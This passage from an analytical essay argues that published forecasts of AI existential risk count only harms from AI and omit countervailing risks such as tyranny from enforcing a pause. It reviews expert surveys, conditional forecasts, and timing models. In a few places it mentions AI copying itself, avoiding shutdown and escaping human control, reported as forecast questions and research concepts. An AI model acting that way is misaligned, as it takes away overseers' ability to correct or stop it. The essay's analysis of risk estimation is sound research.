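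The organisers came closer to a net question in a survey after the tournament. They told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, has arisen by 2070, and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, this time without specifying a cause. The median was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 experts. Taken literally, these are estimates of total extinction risk if humanity builds AGI. A net estimate also requires the total risk if humanity does not build it, and Hadshar reports no question about that.

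Hadshar's table presents the answers as extinction risk from AI and compares them with the same people's earlier forecasts for AI alone, which were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. By that comparison, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate. But the question named no cause, so its literal counterpart is the tournament's forecast of extinction from any cause, which was also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. By that comparison, AGI adds nothing to the risk. This is not good evidence that AGI is harmless, because the two sets of respondents differ and many of them may have assumed that the organisers meant extinction by AI. Still, the same answers support either conclusion, depending on whether the reader takes the question to be about AI alone or about any cause.

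### Two questions from 2026 about any cause

A similar ambiguity affects one of the highest recent estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Most of them already work on these dangers, so high estimates are unsurprising.

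The question does not mention AI, and respondents interpreted it in different ways. One cited the race between companies and countries to build superintelligence. Another thought most of the risk came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The median combines both readings, so anyone who quotes 25% as the chance that AI destroys humanity is adding a cause the organisers did not specify.

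The wording could even cover a tyranny that governments create to stop AI, if the respondent counts its subjects as disempowered. When the organisers asked how the field should direct its resources, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on takeovers by people who use AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. But that danger comes from building AI, and the survey has no question about dictatorships that result from preventing it.

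The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI and about all causes more systematically in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Participants estimated the chance that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by its end, first from any cause and then as a direct result of AI. They gave separate estimates for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

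The table gives the experts' medians. The middle row, for forecasts without a scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 7% (inferred) |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
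| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

The 7% is inferred from the Institute's calculation of what share of total risk each person attributed to AI. The median expert's share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. If 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. Dividing one median by another is rough, but the same method gives 15% for rapid progress, which matches the published figure.

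On these numbers, moving from slow to rapid AI progress raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by 8 percentage points and total risk by about the same amount. The risk from everything else stays at about 5%. The experts therefore seem to have expected AI to do little, on balance, to protect humanity from other mass disasters by 2100. The rise in total risk is the closest thing to a net estimate in any of these surveys, and it is almost the same as the gross estimate. However, it compares rapid progress with slow progress, not with a world that never builds advanced AI, and it excludes lasting tyranny because it counts only deaths.

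Gross figures also depend on what each forecaster counts as an AI catastrophe. Some of the experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every possible route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial threats in their own right. If a faulty AI warning system led two countries into nuclear war, one forecaster might call it an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear one. Their gross estimates would differ even if they expected the same events. A question about deaths from any cause avoids this problem because forecasters don't have to decide what to blame.

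### Risks in one wave, benefits in the next

The ninth wave also covered two subjects that matter for safeguard risk. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, under rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. None of the reported forecasts connects these two subjects. The Institute could have asked whether government restrictions would make authoritarian rule more or less likely, or how they would affect deaths from all causes.

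It left questions about the benefits of AI to the tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. The Forecasting Research Institute has now published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The wave also covered economic growth, life satisfaction and how much people would need to be paid to give up AI for a month.

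The benefits do not include a reduced risk of catastrophe. The panel estimated how many people AI might save from malaria but not how far it might lower the chance of an engineered pandemic. Anyone comparing the two waves would therefore count the rare disasters AI might cause but not those it might prevent. The any-cause forecasts in the ninth wave do reflect this protection, but only as part of a single total.

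The eighth wave, in April and May, had included an overall judgment of AI's effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Many of those who expected a positive effect presumably also saw some risk of catastrophe. An overall judgment covers jobs, health and much else, so it can't replace an estimate of net existential risk.

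### Conditional forecasts

None of these surveys asks for total risk both with and without advanced AI. Researchers have made similar comparisons, but with AI as the only danger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reported on a study of 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The threshold for catastrophe was far below extinction: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. When the experts assumed that cost-effective mitigations were in place, they rated every risk lower, and only five stayed above 10%.

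This compares a world with safeguards to a world without them, which most surveys do not do. It is still a gross comparison, because all 24 risks are harms from AI. One of the five that stayed above 10% was the centralisation of power, so the experts could have recorded some political side effects there, but a mitigation that caused a war or delayed a vaccine would have looked like a pure gain. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute took a similar approach when they brought together professional forecasters and subject experts to identify which AI policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals. A 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to resolve their differences, also concentrated on catastrophes caused by AI.

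Even the right pair of questions might not show how AI itself affects total risk. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example from politics in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A forecaster may expect a weak economy if the Democrats win an election because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weak. The forecast would be correct even if the Democrats did the economy no harm. Similarly, AI progress might be slow because a major war had destroyed the factories that make AI chips. Forecasters would then be right to expect more deaths from war in futures with slow progress, although slow AI had not caused the war. To avoid this problem, anyone asking about a world without advanced AI would have to specify why nobody builds it.

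Survey organisers have to limit their questions because people get tired. AI models don't, and the Forecasting Research Institute now publishes a regular forecast by four of them. In September 2026 their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3% from AI and 19% from any cause. The Institute has also begun to collect forecasts from them that assume different policies. These could eventually be used to estimate a particular safeguard's net effect on risk, if they cover all causes of catastrophe and the models are good enough. The models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones, and experts he spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters on those. Researchers are testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a player can reload a saved position, change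 one thing and see what follows.

### Gross answers and net decisions

Readers use gross estimates to decide what to do about AI, even though the estimates answer a narrower question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted by its authors in October 2026, argues that people concerned with AI safety rely heavily on extinction forecasts to guide policy. The essay grants that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be enough to make AI a top priority if the number could be trusted, but it objects that the numbers are guesses. Even if a 10% estimate were perfectly reliable, a government could not tell from it whether a ban was worth its dangers.

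One reply is that readers are making the mistake. Grace and colleagues published their exact wording and the number of people who answered each version, and nothing in the wording suggests that humanity would be 5 percentage points safer without AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament also treated probabilities and priorities separately. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk.

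The reply clears the respondents, who honestly answered the question they were asked, but it is a weaker defence of the organisers. Even a reader who notices that 5% is a gross figure cannot turn it into a net one, because nobody collected estimates of the countervailing risks. Organisers also know that people will use their results to make decisions. Grace and colleagues begin their paper by describing how governments and companies are trying to deal with AI's opportunities and threats, and they offer the researchers' predictions as evidence for the judgments involved. In the post-tournament survey, the published summary itself presented answers to a question about extinction from any cause as a figure for AI.

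This explanation also does not apply to authors who choose their own questions. In their paper on how AI could make other existential catastrophes more likely, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set the net effect aside and said their discussion of AI's benefits would be "minimal". It is legitimate to narrow a paper's subject this way, but no organiser had required it, so the omission must reflect what they found important or thought they could answer.

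The economist Jason Abaluck has given his own reason for preferring a narrower forecast. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he proposed that AI models with access to the leading companies' code and research notes continually forecast the risk of specific disasters if current plans go ahead. A high enough risk would trigger government action, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen. For example, he wrote that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action.

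A gross figure works well as a warning in a case like that. Other existential catastrophes are unlikely within a single year, so a short pause gives up little protection against them. On Carlsmith's assumption of 0.1% a year, their risk would be a hundred times smaller than the risk from AI. This argument is weaker when the 10% is spread over a century. Even in the short run, it does not justify leaving out safeguard risk, because the powers a government takes for a one-year pause could outlast it.

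Abaluck wrote that forecasts of how risk would change under different regulations are in principle more relevant to decisions than the forecasts he proposed, which would estimate the danger under current plans. He chose the narrower question because he thought answers to the broader one would depend heavily on the details of each regulation, whereas his forecasts could at least show that some action was needed.

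## Explanation three: countervailing risks are too hard to model

Abaluck avoided forecasting the effects of regulation because they depend so heavily on its details. Every countervailing risk raises the same problem, and any number for these risks would be a guess, so a cautious estimator might leave them all out of a published figure.

If countervailing risks are omitted because they are too hard to model, past attempts to weigh them should have failed or given answers that depend entirely on arbitrary inputs. Estimators should also be reluctant to publish other numbers that are just as hard to justify, including the gross estimate of AI risk itself.

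### What a net estimate requires

To make a net estimate, a forecaster first has to decide why the comparison world lacks advanced AI. A treaty banning the technology might require inspectors to watch every large data centre for centuries, while no enforcement would be needed if the technology were impossible. The forecaster must also imagine how biology, weapons and politics would develop over that time without advanced AI.

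The risks a safeguard creates depend on its form. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares several ways of pausing AI. A leading developer could pause until a rival catches up. This would need no new authority, but leads are now only a few months long. A national moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted military work, it could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. An international ban that covered military work would close that gap, but it might become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere, and its enforcement system might grow into a global tyranny. Looser enforcement would reduce that danger but push research into secret programmes and uncooperative states.

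The dangers also affect one another. An agreement to pause could lead countries to accuse each other of cheating, and the quarrel could start a war, which could then end the agreement and set off a rush to build AI. Even four dangers (an AI catastrophe, a lasting tyranny, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic), each of which may or may not happen, can combine in 16 ways. Fully describing their probabilities takes 15 numbers, since the last one follows from the rest, and comparing a world with a safeguard to a world without it takes 30.

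Nobody can check most of these estimates against events. Humanity will follow only one course, so forecasts about the courses it doesn't take can never be tested. Other forecasts, such as that a tyranny will last a thousand years, cover too long a period for anyone alive today to confirm them.

### Published guesses about tyranny and other dangers

People have nevertheless published some of the inputs. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He put the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and at 25% if it falls to one.

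Spread evenly, 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century, which is small compared with most estimates of AI risk. But the two conditional figures differ by a factor of 250, so the danger of a safeguard would depend mostly on whether it required a world government. Caplan's figures are guesses, and they aren't about bans on AI. They also don't show how much of the 25% risk a world government would itself cause.

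Bostrom discussed a possible safeguard in much more detail in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that if future technologies let a few people cause mass destruction, preventing it could require much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software sends anything suspicious to human officers. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP. He recognised that such a system could serve a despot, but gave no probability for that outcome.

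Surveillance of this kind would also catch people making dangerous pathogens. A regime set up to stop AI could therefore reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, which would restore some of the protection humanity gave up by forgoing AI. An estimator who added the danger of tyranny and the lost protection separately would miss this interaction.

An estimate of the protection that AI might provide depends mainly on the risks from other sources. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes its figures for those risks from Ord's book.

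| Danger other than AI | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

The first three rows combine to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and the rest add very little. One of the three covers unforeseen dangers, so no one can say how much AI would help against them.

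Other forecasters give much lower figures. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points and everything else for about 2. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament implied only 0.62% for everything other than AI. Ord's definition is broader because it includes catastrophes that people survive, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Metaculus forecasters also have an incentive to underestimate the risk, since they couldn't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

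### Risk per year and one-off risk

The published attempts are mostly about how long humanity should wait before building superintelligence. They depend on Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that from asteroids or nuclear war, accumulates with each year that humanity remains exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and ends once humanity has survived it. Waiting adds to the total state risk but gives researchers time to reduce the step risk.

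In a worked example, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to make the technology safe. If so, each year of delay cuts the risk by about 1 percentage point. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural dangers together add only about 0.003 points a year, so waiting removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

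Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, make the comparison much closer. They create step risks of their own, and a safe superintelligence that arrived first might prevent the harm. If their combined 8% risk is spread evenly over the century, each year of delay adds about 0.08 percentage points, and the ratio falls from 300 to about 12. The risk could instead be concentrated in a few decades, and a delay that covered them would then add much more. McAleese concluded that a short delay would probably still lower total risk, but that waiting hundreds or thousands of years would be unwise.

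McAleese defended his rough inputs by noting that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough. That works when the ratio is 300, but when it is 12, a tenfold error in the rate of safety progress makes the two sides of the comparison nearly equal. His calculation also includes no harm from delay itself, such as harm from what governments would have to do to enforce it.

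A simple formula shows how much the uncertainty matters. Let m be the yearly risk from other dangers, p0 the risk of launching superintelligence today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Assume that a successful launch ends all other dangers. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of survival is:

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Their product is highest when the risk from AI has fallen to m / (m + r). Bostrom mentions an earlier model of this kind in his review of previous work. The table applies the formula to a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

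| Yearly risk from other dangers | Best time to launch | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |

Changing the estimated risk from other dangers a hundredfold moves the best date by 43 years, but waiting is best in all three rows. The speed of safety research matters even more. With other dangers at 0.1% a year, the best wait is 7 years if research halves AI risk every year, and 79 years if research cuts it by only 1% a year. The gross estimate also depends on that speed, so an estimator who leaves out other dangers still faces this uncertainty.

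The formula leaves out ways that delay could make AI itself more dangerous. McAleese discussed one, a hardware overhang, in which cheap, powerful chips accumulate during the delay until many small groups can afford to build a superintelligence.

### Other dangers as a discount rate

Growiec and Prettner asked how large a risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for the much faster growth that advanced AI might bring. Under their preferred assumptions, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and there is a limit to how much extra wealth can benefit people. A planner who discounts future benefits by 3% a year would then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%.

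They then considered adding a constant yearly risk m of extinction from other causes. With a discount rate of ρ, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−ρt), and the chance that anybody is alive to enjoy it is e^(−mt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ + m)t), so the extra risk has the same effect as raising the discount rate to ρ + m.

This usually makes little difference to their main result. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 5%, which is equivalent to adding a 2% chance of extinction every year, lowers the acceptable AI risk only from 0.280% to 0.278%. The effect is larger when risk aversion is low enough that the value of wealth has no ceiling. In that case, the acceptable risk falls from 45% to 34%.

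However, a risk that enters only through the discount rate is the same with and without AI, so it is not a countervailing risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledged that AI might reduce m by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets. It might also raise m by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. They did not estimate either effect, because they judged the danger from AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the other risks AI might reduce.

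They argue for this by comparing how long humanity could expect to last under different risks. With natural dangers alone, it could probably expect at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, while AI without a guarantee of safety would probably shorten it to decades. But a one-off risk of 10%, followed by safety, reduces expected lifespan by only a tenth. To reduce it from thousands of years to decades, AI would have to either be almost certain to destroy humanity or stay dangerous year after year. The comparison therefore assumes a much more dangerous AI than most published estimates do.

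The omitted effect can also be large in their own model. If other dangers carry the 0.1% yearly risk that Carlsmith assumed, and safe AI would remove it, their formulas give a maximum acceptable AI risk of about 3.5%, more than twelve times the original 0.28%. Even with a yearly risk of 0.01%, the limit roughly doubles, to 0.6%. The planner in this model gains little from extra wealth, so a small improvement in the chance of survival can be worth more than a very large rise in income.

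In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats other dangers in much the same way. He notes that they could be included through the discount factor and would change the results little if they were small. His main calculation starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk from AI over a decade.

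In the model, the only cost of that spending is lower consumption. A dollar for technical research and a dollar for a worldwide surveillance force are interchangeable as long as they reduce AI risk equally. Jones could include other existential risks with a small change to one parameter, but to include safeguard risk he would have to describe what the money buys.

### Ordinary deaths on the other side of the scale

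Some work does weigh AI risk against the lives AI would save, but most of those lives would otherwise be lost to illness and old age. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Jones later called it a surprising finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

Bostrom's paper on timing makes a similar comparison. It considers only people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when:

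(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom used the calculation to show that going without superintelligence is also deadly for people alive today. He did not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he then added safety progress, discounting and risk aversion to the calculation.

In Bostrom's first timing model, a launch risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 8 months. For the same risk and rate of progress, the survival formula gave 29 years, assuming other existential dangers of 0.1% a year. Almost all of the difference comes from what each calculation counts as the harm of waiting. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the existential risk assumed in the survival formula. A reader who took his 8 months as an answer about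 existential risk would be badly misled.

In the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the text was already so long, and that he might never finish it. In the paper, he also writes that a complete analysis may be infeasible and is certainly too complex for a single paper, so difficulty was probably part of the reason. But much of the length comes from seven increasingly detailed treatments of ordinary mortality, several of which also depend on guesses about safety progress.

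Readers of the online version objected strongly to the focus on people alive today. One argued that most people care about more than their own remaining years, including whether their children flourish and whether the world continues. Another said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the focus on living people as a complete view, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. Some readers pointed out that ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and he agreed that this would justify waiting longer.

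One commenter tested how much the results depend on this standpoint. In the example with a 20% launch risk, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

Bostrom also listed more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Besides tyranny and secret development, they include recession, political violence and longer exposure to other dangers that AI could have reduced. His timing models include none of these political harms. They can represent the length of a delay, but not whether it comes from a company testing its product for an extra year or a world government forbidding the product.

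### Safeguards that postpone a failure

A safeguard can also make an AI catastrophe more likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue this in *AI Safety* with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death.

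The argument about AI has the same structure. It assumes that a serious safety failure will happen eventually and will be worse if AI is more powerful at the time. If safeguards postpone the first failure while AI continues to improve, they increase the expected harm. Cappelen and Hawthorne, who also worked on *AI Survival Stories*, and their coauthor Dever present this as a philosophical puzzle and ask advocates of AI safety to explain which assumption they reject.

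Safety measures might improve faster than the danger grows, so that no serious failure ever happens. The paper casts doubt on this because safeguards depend on fallible people and machines, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. Other measures might limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. The benefits of operating AI safely for longer might also outweigh the harm of a worse accident at the end.

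The answer depends on how often a safeguard prevents failure altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first serious failure has a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe if it comes soon and a 10% chance if it comes later, and that people learn enough from any lesser failure to prevent another. A safeguard that only postpones the failure raises the risk from 2% to 10%. If a safeguard has a probability s of preventing the failure and otherwise postpones it, the risk becomes (1 − s) × 10%, which is below 2% only if s is greater than 80%.

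This argument depends heavily on the assumption that people learn from early accidents. If they would ignore an early accident and continue as before, an early failure protects nobody, and postponing it may do no harm. An estimator therefore needs a view of how governments and companies respond to accidents to decide even whether a safeguard raises or lowers the risk. Carlsmith had to make a similar judgment about warning shots for his gross estimate.

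### Wide error bars and missing numbers

These attempts confirm that the inputs are weak. Estimates of non-AI risk differ by a factor of more than ten, Caplan's conditional figures differ by a factor of 250, and the best time to launch superintelligence ranges from months to decades away, depending partly on whose deaths count. Any precise net estimate based on these inputs would be suspect.

Gross estimates have the same weakness. Growiec and Prettner collected published probabilities of AI catastrophe that range from below 0.01% to above 95%, a wider spread than in any of the disagreements about other dangers. No one can check these estimates against outcomes in time to use them, either. Growiec and Prettner responded by calculating how much AI risk would be acceptable instead of forecasting it. That choice is consistent, but difficulty is a poor reason to publish a number for AI and none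 for the dangers of stopping it.

A better argument for leaving out forgone protection is that AI may be as likely to raise other dangers as to lower them, and by equal amounts. An estimator who believes this can reasonably take zero as the best guess for the net effect. But that zero is a judgment about the world, and the estimator could publish it with a range around it. The argument is weaker for a permanent worldwide ban, because people have specific reasons to expect that enforcing one would concentrate power.

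A decision also doesn't require all 30 probabilities in the earlier example. Forecasters can estimate the two totals directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did for different rates of AI progress. This lets them allow for interactions without listing every combination, though it doesn't make the future easier to predict.

An estimator can also work out how large an unknown danger would have to be to change a decision. On McAleese's figures, a ten-year delay would cut AI risk by about 10 percentage points and add about 0.8 points from other dangers, so it would lower total risk unless enforcing it added more than about 9 points, for example through lasting tyranny. Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny is well above that limit for a world with a single government (25%) but far below it for a world that keeps its independent countries (0.1%). His figures cover a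 thousand years and don't address a ten-year delay, so they can't settle whether the delay would lower total risk. But they suggest that an estimator should work out whether enforcement would require a world government before trying to refine the probability of tyranny.

Difficulty is a more plausible reason for omitting safeguard risk than for omitting forgone protection. McAleese and Carlsmith both estimated the risk from other dangers during a delay, but neither estimated the risk that enforcement might lead to tyranny. The first estimate requires only a yearly risk, while the second requires a description of institutions that do not exist. Yet Caplan had published conditional probabilities of lasting tyranny in 2008, more than a decade before either estimate. His guesses were no less certain than many that AI researchers now give for extinction, so difficulty explains wide error bars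 much better than it explains the lack of any estimate.

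## Explanation four: the interests and mental habits of estimators

If difficulty doesn't explain why so few people estimate the dangers of stopping AI, the estimators' interests and mental habits may. Many of them feared AI before they began to estimate its risk, and a figure that counts only the danger from AI helps anyone who wants governments to act against it.

This charge often combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, selection, is that people who fear AI are more likely to study it, so their views dominate the published figures even if they are all honest. The second, motivated reasoning, is that estimators favour the conclusion they want, knowingly or not. The third is that mental shortcuts distort estimators' judgment whatever conclusion they want. Only selection has direct evidence from people who estimate AI risk. The experiments on mental shortcuts concern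 technologies such as nuclear power, and the documented cases of interested parties pressing for a one-sided count come from American regulation.

### Who makes the estimates

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk, who were also his friends and colleagues, were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. He added in a footnote that the same was true of him, since he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk. He expected this to bias his thinking in ways that were difficult to correct. He tried to allow for it in his probabilities, but only "hazily".

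An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 equally well-informed people have considered AI risk, and that all of them reason well and report their estimates honestly. Of these, 600 put the risk at 1%, 300 at 5% and 100 at 20%, so the average is 4.1%. Suppose also that people become AI risk researchers in proportion to their worry: 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 20% of the third. The field then has 41 members, and their average estimate is 11.7%, nearly three times the average for everyone.

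This kind of selection raises gross estimates, but it doesn't explain why people publish gross estimates rather than net ones. To explain that, the field would also have to select people by which danger they fear. Somebody who worries mainly about surveillance may join a civil liberties group and never publish an estimate for AI, which would leave the estimating to people who think less about surveillance. That is plausible, but Carlsmith's remark is evidence only that his circle was unusually worried about AI.

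In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared the views of people working in different parts of AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

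| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

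The first row supports Carlsmith's remark. Safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the other two groups leaned slightly towards it. But the safety group had at most about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Field also warned that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

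Field's main result was that opinions fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that humans can control and the other seeing it as an agent that might escape control. People in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

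Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also asked respondents to read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and found no clear change in their views.

None of the nine statements was about the dangers of a ban or the disasters AI might prevent, so the survey can't show that safety researchers overlook either one. The closest one was that safety work slows progress and wastes time, and the groups hardly differed on it. People in industry, who might seem to have the most to lose from delay, disagreed with it most.

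### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

If concern about AI caused the omission, sceptics should be less prone to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in the spring of 2023, in which sceptics and people concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community, which has put a great deal of money and effort into AI risk. Such referrals select for concern about AI, which the organisers wanted in this case.

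The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background papers, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. During the project, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned.

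The organisers found moderate evidence that the two sides had not misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Short-term predictions did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned).

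They disagreed more about what would follow. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant gave 2045. But the sceptics and the concerned gave similar odds, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause extinction, population collapse or widespread misery within a thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute traced part of the disagreement to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

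These findings explain why people disagree about the size of the gross estimate. They don't show that worried people are the ones who leave out countervailing risks, because the organisers asked both camps to forecast catastrophes caused by AI. One sceptic also wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that most of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. This sceptic went straight from a gross estimate to a policy conclusion without considering the response's possible downsides.

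In a small example of how safeguards enter a forecast, six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them cited the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They expected a stronger response and therefore less danger from AI. The forecast had no way to include any harm the response might do.

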